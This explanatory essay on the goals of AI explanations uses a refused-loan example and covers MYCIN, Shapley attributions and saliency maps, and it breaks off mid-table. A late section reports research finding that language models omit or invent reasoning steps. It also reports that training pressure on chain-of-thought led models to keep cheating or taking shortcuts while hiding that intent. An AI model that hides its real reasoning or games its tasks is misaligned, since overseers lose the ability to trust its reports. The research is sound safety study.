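# What AI explanations are for: justification, transparency, conceptualisation, learning and bias verification

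## Five questions an AI explanation can answer

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to give people usable information about what AI systems do and why. People need this information because most current systems are trained on data instead of following decision rules written by hand. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, and the resulting model can be accurate even though nobody, including its makers, can tell by looking at it why it produced a particular result. Doctors, judges and bankers who take advice from such systems want reasons for it, and so do the patients, defendants and borrowers affected.

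*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design guide for explanations that non-technical people can use, describes a narrow and a broad sense of "explanation" in this field. The narrow sense covers only information that reveals the model's decision process. The broad sense also includes background, such as the data behind the model and its record of performance. The broad sense is more useful because people ask an AI system more than one kind of question. An explanation is therefore information that a person receives in answer to a question about an AI system or its output, and "why?" can stand for at least five such questions.

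### One refused loan

Take an imaginary bank that scores loan applications with a formula small enough to work out by hand:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years at address

The bank measures each quantity from the average applicant, so 0 means average and a negative number means below average. It refuses any application that scores below 0. One applicant earns a bit more than average (income 0.5), owes a good deal more (debt 1) and has moved recently (years at address −0.5). Her score is 1 − 3 − 0.5 = −2.5, so the bank refuses her application, and she asks why.

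The bank could show her the arithmetic: income added 1 point, debt took away 3, the recent move took away another half, and the total fell below the cutoff. This serves the goal of transparency, which is to show how the system actually reached its answer. For a formula this small, the explanation is complete because the system did nothing else. But she can check every step and still not know why a unit of debt takes away 3 points rather than 1, or whether 3 is sensible.

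The bank needs evidence from outside the formula to justify the refusal. Suppose its records show that people with debts and incomes like hers have often fallen behind on their payments. That is a reason to think the refusal was a good decision, and the goal of justification is to give such reasons. The reasons need not have produced the decision. The same records would support the refusal equally well if a clerk had made it on a hunch, or if the formula had used only her address and not her debt. So a person can receive a sound justification and still know nothing about how the system works.

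She may first need to know what the bank means by "debt", because she paid off her credit card last month. The term may cover every balance on her credit file at the end of the last quarter, including a loan she co-signed for her brother. Telling her this serves conceptualisation, the goal of making clear what the system's terms mean. She could not have learned this from the arithmetic or the repayment records, because both use the word "debt" without defining it.

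An explanation can also aim at learning, which means leaving the user with knowledge of the domain that they can use without the system. A loan officer, for example, might explain how lenders in general weigh debts against income, and how to work out what monthly payment a household can afford. This does little for the current application, but next year the applicant could judge for herself whether she can afford a loan from another lender with a different formula. Understanding household finance is different from knowing how this bank scores applicants, and a person can have either without the other.

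Finally, she may suspect that "years at address" stands in for something the bank should not use, such as her age or the fact that she recently immigrated. Bias verification aims to let someone check for this. Without the address term, her score is 1 − 3 = −2, still a refusal, so the address did not decide her case. But it would decide the case of a neighbour with the same income, the same short stay and a debt of only 0.25. He scores 1 − 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.25 and is refused, whereas without the address term he would score 0.25 and get the loan. Finding that the address did not decide one applicant's case therefore doesn't rule out that it decides another's. And although the arithmetic shows that the address counts, it can't show what the address stands in for, or whether it ought to count at all.

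A bank can therefore give a true answer to the wrong question, for instance by showing the arithmetic to someone who wants to know whether the weights are fair.

### The form of an explanation is not its goal

Explanations also differ in form, which is easy to confuse with purpose. A rule trace lists the steps the system took, down to "score below 0, therefore refuse". A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output (income +1, debt −3, address −0.5). A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. With the applicant's other inputs unchanged, any one of these changes would have led the bank to approve her loan: a debt of one sixth or less, an income of 1.75 or more, or a value of 2 or more for years at address. An example-based explanation shows her a similar past case and its outcome. A written rationale is a paragraph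 of ordinary prose ("your existing debts are high for your income"). A loan officer or a language model might write it, and it may or may not match what the formula did.

Each of these forms of explanation can serve more than one goal. If the bank shows her a past case in which it also refused an applicant with nearly the same figures, she learns something about how the system behaves. If it shows her a similar applicant who got a loan and then defaulted, she has a reason to think the refusal was wise. She can also use the attribution to see how the score came about or to check the address line for bias, but it does little to justify the refusal until someone adds evidence that the weights are good ones.

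Jin and colleagues built their framework on this separation. They collected twelve forms of explanation that need no technical knowledge. Eight explain through features, examples or rules, and the other four give supplementary information about the input, the output, the dataset and the system's performance. They put each form on a card and had 32 laypeople select and sort the cards for four decision tasks, in health, safety, finance and education. They treated a person's purpose as a separate question and matched forms to purposes afterwards. *Tell me more* (2024), which proposes a framework for explaining AI in conversation, goes further by separating the user's intent, the question the user asks and the type of explanation given in response.

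### MYCIN, and the reasons its rules left out

The list of goals goes back to MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infections and the antibiotics to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from human experts, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. MYCIN worked backwards to identify the organism making a patient ill. It searched for rules that could identify the organism, treated each condition in those rules as a new goal, and continued until it needed information that only the physician could supply, then prompted the physician for it.

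At that point the physician could type WHY or HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. WHY displays the rule MYCIN is applying. The laboratory findings so far are a negative gram stain, a rod shape and an ability to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY explains that knowing the family helps to identify the organism, which is the next goal up. HOW shows the basis for what the program has already concluded. For the finding about oxygen, it gives the number of another rule, and for the gram stain it gives "You said so", with the number of the question the physician had answered.

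These explanations took the designers little work. The program kept a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried on each, and it could print any rule as a sentence because it had English templates for the 60 or so building blocks experts used to write rules. Gilbert observes that expert systems from MYCIN onwards used the stack of unresolved goals to explain the current question and the record of inferences to explain the conclusion.

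MYCIN's WHY, however, meant something different from the refused applicant's "why?" *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982; published as a journal article in 1983) explains that the command meant "How is this information useful?" A physician had no command for asking why a rule was *correct*, and the program had no answer to print.

Clancey ran into this when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. His standard example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but that reason appears nowhere in the rules, because MYCIN could withhold the drug without it. Physicians mostly skip the reason too, since the steps between "child" and "no tetracycline" hardly change from one patient to the next. Clancey found that they very often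 could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that the puzzle began for him in 1975, when he knew what every word of the rule meant but still could not see why it was right.

Clancey sorted the justifications for rules into four kinds: a definition, an identifying property, a fact about the world and a causal argument. For the first three, it is enough to name the kind. Causal rules are harder to justify because there is always a further step to ask about, and the tetracycline chain soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. People stop asking long before that, and Clancey suggested that they are satisfied once the explanation connects with something they already accept, such as the idea that a drug should not disfigure a child.

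His report also found gaps that fall under other goals. If a user asks why MYCIN considered bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis, the true answer may be that it tried its rules in numerical order. That answer is fully transparent but doesn't justify the order. The knowledge base also didn't state anywhere that *E. coli* is a bacterium, so it couldn't help a student who didn't know the term, which is a failure of conceptualisation. Clancey's example for learning is that medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this picture, but it still works as a memory aid, so an explanation can help someone learn even if it is false as a justification.

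The obvious remedy was to put the missing reasons into the machine, which William Swartout tried to do with his program XPLAIN. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* states that a consultant program has to explain what it is doing and justify why it is doing it. Clancey later became less sure that there is a fixed set of such reasons. In 1993 he wrote that he had first thought of a rule's justification as an objective record of why the rule is correct, but had come to see it as a design rationale, one of many that people could give for or against a rule as circumstances change.

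### From two commands to a list of goals

Leake (1991) objected to theories that judged all explanations by one standard, because explanations need to contain very different information for different purposes. Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt (2005) applied this idea to case-based reasoning, a type of AI that handles a new problem by finding a similar old one, and listed the goals an explanation can serve. Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008) restated the list in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*: transparency (how the system reached the answer), justification (why the answer is good), relevance (why a question matters), conceptualisation (what the concepts mean) and learning (about the domain).

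Their own system, CREEK, had been tested on hospital wards, where it tried to recognise the kind of situation under way. It supported three of the five goals. For transparency, it drew the links between the current situation and the stored one it had matched, such as the presence of the same nurse and the same roles. For conceptualisation, the user could open the entry for that nurse, whom the system identified only by a code, and see her role and usual location. For justification, CREEK showed why it treated 10:02 and 10:40 as close. The times on file ran from 09:50 to 16:10, and on that scale they were 95% similar.

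That last example is doubtful by Kofod-Petersen and colleagues' own definition. The 95% is one more step in the calculation, which shows how the system arrived at "close" but gives no reason to believe that two ward situations forty minutes apart are of the same kind. If people who work with the distinction can make this mistake, much of what systems offer as justification is probably more detailed transparency.

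Other writers make the same distinction in different terms, which can confuse a newcomer. Clancey used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms. For Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), an explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to its recipient. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that transparency matters less than "justifiability", by which they mean an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct.

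Relevance is the goal from 2005 that has since lost ground. An explanation of relevance tells the user why the system is asking a question, as MYCIN's WHY did. McSherry (2005) offered a version for recommender systems, in which the program explains a question by how well it separates the remaining options. In the loan example, suppose the bank asked for one item at a time and already had the applicant's income and debt, which come to −2. If years at address can add at most 1.5, no answer to that question can save the application, and the applicant could fairly ask why the bank wants to know. But the bank takes in a finished form, as many machine-learning models take in a finished image or record, so it has no questions to explain. Relevance still matters as much as it did for MYCIN when a system chooses what to ask, as a chatbot taking a medical history does.

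Bias verification is missing from the 2005 list. One likely reason is that experts wrote the rules of older systems in plain English, so anyone could have read them and spotted an improper factor. Once systems learned from data, improper factors could get in without anyone putting them there. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists bias mitigation as a separate goal, since explanations can help ordinary users inspect whether a system is biased, for example in assessing criminal risk or setting loan and insurance rates. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, also treats fairness separately in its guidance for organisations that have to explain AI-assisted decisions, in some cases by law. Its *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes a "fairness explanation" from a "rationale explanation". Four of the five goals in the loan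 example therefore come from Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt, and the fifth, bias verification, comes from later lists like these.

### Lists that start from the user

There are many other lists, and they differ. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a broad survey of the field, found that almost none of the papers it reviewed fully agreed on what an explainable model should achieve. I think much of the disagreement comes from mixing the questions people ask with the effects designers hope for.

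Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems*, show the mixture across 217 papers, selected from 1,209 found in a search in August 2016. The purposes they discuss include winning users' trust, helping them decide better, persuading them to make one particular choice, and giving them a starting point for correcting the system. These are all effects an explanation might have on a person, and several of the five goals could contribute to each. Nunes and Jannach also left out systems that only supply background knowledge about the domain, independent of the decision. That was a reasonable way to keep the work manageable, but it excludes much of what would count as learning and some of conceptualisation. They classed 101 of the 217 papers as proposals of a technique, 89 as descriptions of a tool and only 22 as evaluations,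 so for most of its history the field produced far more techniques and tools than evaluations.

The goals in the EUCA framework are closer to what a person might say aloud. They include calibrating trust in the system, detecting bias, resolving a disagreement with the system, learning from it, improving the outcome it predicts, communicating with others who have a stake in the decision, and writing a report. Detecting bias and learning directly match two of the five goals. The rest are occasions on which someone needs an explanation, and one occasion can raise several questions. Jin and colleagues describe an AI system that estimates the price of a house. The seller wants to know what would raise the price, and a counterfactual may be all she needs. The estate agent wants to know why the system's estimate differs from hers. She may have to find out how the system reached its figure, what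 it counts as a "renovated" kitchen, and whether its figure is better supported than her own. These questions correspond to transparency, conceptualisation and justification.

Trust is not one of the five, although it appears on nearly every list of this kind. The 2019 survey touches on the reason, which is that a model's ability to inspire trust does not make it explainable. If the bank sent the refused applicant a courteous letter with a diagram and a senior manager's signature, she might well be more willing to accept the decision. She would still not know how it was made, whether it was a good one, what "debt" meant, how to judge the next offer, or whether her recent move had counted against her.

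## Transparency: how the system reached its answer

Suppose the bank writes to the refused applicant that her existing debts are high for her income. The formula doesn't compare debt with income. It subtracts 3 points for each unit of debt, whatever the applicant's income. The letter is therefore wrong about this part of the calculation, although she would probably accept it as an accurate description.

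An explanation serves transparency to the extent that it is faithful, meaning it reports what actually produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a persuasive explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

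Researchers therefore can't measure faithfulness by asking people what they think of an explanation, or even by checking whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

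Jacovi and Goldberg also think we should ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and range of inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful or not. An explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so a critic who searches long enough will find an input where the two differ.

A perfectly faithful explanation is easy to produce. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that any program can "explain" itself by printing the contents of its memory at every instruction, and a neural network can do so by printing all its weights and activations. Such a printout is accurate but unusable, so the difficulty is producing a faithful explanation that a person can follow.

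### Models people can follow, and accounts of models they can't

One solution is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three levels at which a model can be transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that training will settle on a single solution.

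The loan formula is simulatable because the applicant can work through it by hand. It is decomposable if someone tells her what "debt" covers. Whether it is algorithmically transparent depends on where the weights 2, −3 and 1 came from. If they came from fitting a linear model to past loans by a standard method, a statistician can prove that the fitting leads to one answer, but no such proof is possible if a committee negotiated them.

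The third term has since shifted in meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three names but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematics can be inspected from input to output. That is a property of the finished model, whereas Lipton meant a property of the learning process that produced it.

A model can be transparent at one level and opaque at another. Lipton used this to argue against the common belief that linear models are always clearer than deep neural networks. No person can simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs. A linear model that performs well may also depend on inputs so heavily engineered that they no longer mean anything to a reader, while a deep network often takes in raw words or pixels. Even a readable weight can mislead, since the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether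 the model's inputs also identify people who are old, very young or have weak immune systems.

If a model is too complicated to follow, it can only be explained post hoc, by a separate procedure that runs after the model has produced its output. Lipton compares this to the way people explain themselves, since human decisions and explanations may also come from distinct processes. Post-hoc explanation lets engineers keep an accurate but opaque model, but nothing guarantees that the explanation is connected to the model's calculation. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and a second, trained on what human players said about their own moves, supplies the commentary. The commentary can sound right and still have little to do with how the first model chose. Sheh and Monteath add that users may be unable to tell such a rationalisation from an explanation drawn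 from the decision process itself.

Developers who describe their models as transparent need evidence for that too. Many researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation. Later tests cast doubt on this, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as they would any other claim.

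### Dividing a score among its inputs

The best-known post-hoc explanations of opaque models are feature attributions, and a popular way to compute them borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the gap between this output and the average output. Let g(T) be how far the expected output moves from the average once we know only the inputs in a set T. With n inputs, the share of input i is

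φᵢ = Σ [ g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T) ] / [ n × C(n − 1, |T|) ]

The sum runs over every set T that leaves out i, |T| is the number of inputs in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out i. The result is the average change in the expected output when i is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time.

The average score is 0. If the refused applicant's debt comes first, the expected score moves from 0 to −3. If it comes after her income, the score moves from 1 to −2; after her years at address, from −0.5 to −3.5; and last, from 0.5 to −2.5. The formula weights these four cases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, but the change is −3 in every case, so the weights make no difference and debt's share is −3. The same steps give +1 for income and −0.5 for years at address, and the three shares add up to her score of −2.5. *True to the Model or True to the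 Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that in linear models generally, each input's share is its weight in the model multiplied by its difference from the average.

Shapley's rule is appealing partly because it is provably the only one that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Yet *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that a single model can have many different Shapley values. The theorem determines how to divide g, but someone still has to choose g by deciding what the model "would" output when some of its inputs are unknown.

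*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example to show how much depends on the way an unknown input is filled in. A model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. In the case to be explained, both are 1. The two standard ways to fill in an unknown input are the marginal (or interventional) definition, which draws it from its overall distribution and ignores the known input, and the conditional (or observational) definition, which draws it from the cases that match the known input.

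| Inputs known | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The definitions differ only in the third row. Under the marginal definition, learning x2 never changes the expected output, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. Under the conditional definition, whichever input comes first changes the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25.

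The marginal definition assumes that it makes sense to change one input while holding the other fixed. Computing the 0.5 in the third row requires running the model on x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, which never occur together. The conditional definition uses only combinations that do occur, but it assumes that an input should get credit for what it reveals about the others, so x2 gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

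Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal definition, arguing that the question is what causes the model's output, regardless of how the inputs are related in the world. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional definitions depends on whether someone wants to learn about the model or the data. They trained a model on real loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced the top-ranked features with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, as expected, because changing a feature the model doesn't use can't change its prediction. In a second test, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit to related genes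 that the model didn't use.

The marginal definition seems right for transparency, because a person who asks how the system reached its answer should hear that x2 played no part. The conditional definition is useful for spotting stand-ins for protected traits. But suppose a second model outputs x2 instead of x1. The two models differ only on inputs that never arise, yet the second model's marginal shares are 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. So "what the model used" is a fact about how the model is built, and we may never be able to learn it from the model's behaviour on real cases. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume instead that models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way.

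Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two definitions agree when the inputs are statistically independent. Income and debt rarely are, so the figures of +1, −3 and −0.5 depend on using the marginal definition. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they want anyone who publishes an attribution to state them.

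### What attributions can't reveal

Researchers working on images raised a more basic worry, that some explanations might not depend on the model at all. An attribution for an image classifier is usually a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map showing what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. In the other they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

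Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. Some other methods gave mixed results. As layers were randomised, the Integrated Gradients values changed sign almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model or training data, and found some of them strikingly similar. People had found these maps convincing partly because they traced the object, which an edge detector can also do.

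*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test results depend on the images and the task, so the earlier findings about particular methods are less certain than they seemed. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. The tests are still useful for catching a method that ignores the model. But a method can pass and still be wrong about what the model relies on, because nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

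People mostly want an attribution so that they can tell what the model would do if something changed, such as whether a higher income would help or whether the diagnosis would be the same without the watermark on the X-ray. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; journal version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that methods that are both *complete* and *linear* can't answer such questions in general. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the gap between the output and the average output over some set of comparison cases. It is linear if, when a model just adds together separate functions of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

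Now imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near this case, say that the output rises with income or that it falls. Call the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it holds the specificity, and the chance of recognising the second the sensitivity, each taken for the worst model in the class. For any rule the user might adopt, the theorem says that

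specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a coin.

A model with a single input shows why. Completeness forces that input's share to equal the output minus the average output. Two models could both output 0 for an applicant of average income, while near that income one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. Their outputs at incomes far from the average can be chosen so that each model's average over all applicants is −1. Income then gets a share of 0 − (−1) = +1 in both models, although a small raise would help the applicant under one and hurt her under the other.

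The theorem has three conditions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include such bent functions, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. Some comparison cases must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the user must know nothing else that would narrow down the model. The theorem does not apply to the loan formula because the formula is linear. Dividing each of the applicant's shares by her distance from the average gives the exact weights: 2, −3 and 1. The sign of a share can still mislead. For example, her years at address have a share of −0.5, yet staying longer would raise her score.

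A worst-case theorem also leaves open whether attributions work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They checked whether attributions could show which way to move a feature, and whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near a given case, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

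One suggestion is to test the model directly by changing the input and checking whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change with the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. A bank could do this, but the applicant couldn't without access to the model.

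*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) scored 116 internal features of a language model with SHAP, then altered those features to measure their actual effects. The scores correlated somewhat with how much each feature mattered (0.26, where 1 would be perfect), but not detectably with whether it pushed the output up or down (−0.05). The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

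Explanations can also change when the same model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete enough to order every pair. With two closely correlated inputs, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, chance events in training can produce equally good models in which the order of importance is reversed. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, so it isn't stable. They found this instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, and recommend averaging over 25 or more models and reporting ties.

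For transparency this is less damaging than it sounds. If retraining produces a model that leans on a different input, a faithful explanation *should* change. The bank's explanation of this year's model can be correct and still be a poor guide to next year's, or to what matters for repaying loans. (Caraker and colleagues also describe Bilodeau's theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. It doesn't, and SHAP has both.)

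### When a model writes out its own reasoning

Language models seem to offer a way around this, because they can put their reasoning into words. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model uses its earlier steps as input for later ones, so the text can be part of what produces the answer. That makes it more plausible as a faithful account than an explanation written afterwards, but researchers have to test whether it is faithful.

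In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought is faithful only if the answer depends on its steps, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer, and if it leaves out no critical cause. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but concede that this isn't strictly necessary, since a model may reason badly. An accurate report of bad reasoning is still transparent, so soundness belongs more naturally to justification.

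They illustrate the failures with a triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13. A model might write that the longest side is 16, then use 13 in the next step and get the right perimeter, evidently having done some of the work without including it in the written steps. In another case, someone inserts "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the question, and the model copies the wrong total into its last step without indicating its source.

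The experiments mostly follow that second pattern. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted biases in multiple-choice questions, for example by always putting the correct option in the same position in the worked examples. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the bias. When the bias favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. In their written reasoning, the models defended the wrong option and, as Barez and colleagues recount, never mentioned the ordering.

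Those were early models that reasoned only when prompted to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested models trained to reason at length. The researchers gave the models hints such as "the answer is C". When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some models said they saw no hint in the question although their answers relied on it.

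Such tests compare a system's answers without looking inside it. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced which internal components fed into an answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. One route estimated the rough size of the sum, somewhat like adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", while other components worked out the digits, partly from memorised combinations. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. This description is a post-hoc explanation, because the model produced it after answering. The mismatch most likely arose because the model learned to describe addition from text by people who carry the one, but learned to add from different evidence.

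They also traced a model as it wrote a faulty chain of thought. Given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, the model wrote a derivation that used an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach 4. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint and picked 0.8 because it led to 4.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An omission is a milder fault than an invention, because a chain that lists three real influences and leaves out a fourth is still right about those three, while the invented 0.8 misleads the reader about how the answer was reached. The acknowledgement rates of 25% and 39% don't distinguish omissions from inventions, so they don't measure the share of reasoning that is faithful. They do show that readers can't assume a factor played no part just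 because the chain doesn't mention it.

Training can make a model leave more out of its written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for writing in its chain of thought that it meant to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but hid its intent, and they recommend that developers avoid such pressure. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar effect in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its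 reasoning. Lipton had already warned in 2016 that optimising explanations to please people may make them plausible but misleading. A model's faithfulness in one test is therefore weak evidence of how faithful it will be after further training, especially if that training rewards or punishes what it writes.

Many researchers still assume that a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, a central part of the method or a safety claim depended on the chain reflecting the model's real computation. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

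### Seeing the whole model and missing its mistakes

When people can see the entire model and it is simple enough to follow, faithfulness is no longer in doubt. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people catch such a model's errors more easily, in preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a linear model. There were four versions of the model, which used either two features or eight and either showed its weights or was a black box. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same prediction, so that only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, each person worked through twelve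 more. For each one, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

The clear model with two features was simulatable in Lipton's terms, and people who saw it were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow its advice more closely than other people did. The model also priced an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high. People who could see the weights did worse on this apartment than people who saw only a black box, staying closer to the model's inflated figure.

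Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. People busy with a table of weights may not notice that the apartment is unusual. A later experiment supported this, because the disadvantage of the clear model largely went away when the researchers pointed out the unusual features.

Overload explains why the clear model did harm. Its failure to help is less surprising, because predicting a model's output takes different knowledge from correcting it. Anyone who can see the weights can calculate the model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. To recognise that the price is absurd, they have to know that few buyers would pay much for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, and the weights don't contain that information.

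## Justification: why the answer is a good one

Reasons to accept or reject a model's price can come from outside the model. If three similar apartments on the same street sold last month for about the predicted price, those sales support the prediction regardless of how the model arrived at it.

A justification explains why a decision is good, and it need not describe the process that led to it. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a review of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation, takes this definition from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017).

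The cause of an output can be different from a reason for accepting it. Suppose one member of the bank's committee wanted each unit of debt to take 2 points off an applicant's score, another wanted 4, and they split the difference. That is why the formula subtracts 3, but it's no reason to think 3 is right. If the bank later finds that 3 best predicts ten years of repayments, it has a reason to keep the 3, even though the repayment data played no part in choosing it.

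A description of the process can also justify an answer if we already know the process is reliable. Someone who learns that a sum came from a calculator has good grounds for believing it, because she knows calculators add correctly. The refused applicant does not know whether the bank's formula is reliable, so the arithmetic alone gives her no grounds for accepting the result.

The word "why" obscures the difference because it can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller cites from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, not for a purpose, whereas engineers make ball bearings round so that they will roll. Even a "what for" answer may not be a justification. The bank may say that the debt term is there to reduce defaults without showing that it does so.

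Miller also argues that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *instead of* something else. If Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot, that explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Justifications have the same limit. The bank's repayment records may justify refusing this loan rather than granting it in full, but not refusing it rather than offering a smaller one.

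### Four letters to one applicant

A reason is sound if it is true and counts in favour of the decision. An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, and its reason can be sound or unsound. In this example, the bank's records show that heavy debts and missed payments predict default, while a recent move and the application date do not. Here are four letters the bank might send to the applicant whose score was −2.5.

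| Reason in the letter | Faithful? | Sound? | What she may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your debt cost you 3 points, and people with debts like yours often fall behind | Yes | Yes | Her debt counted against her, and rightly |
| Your recent move cost you half a point | Yes | No | The formula contains something she can challenge |
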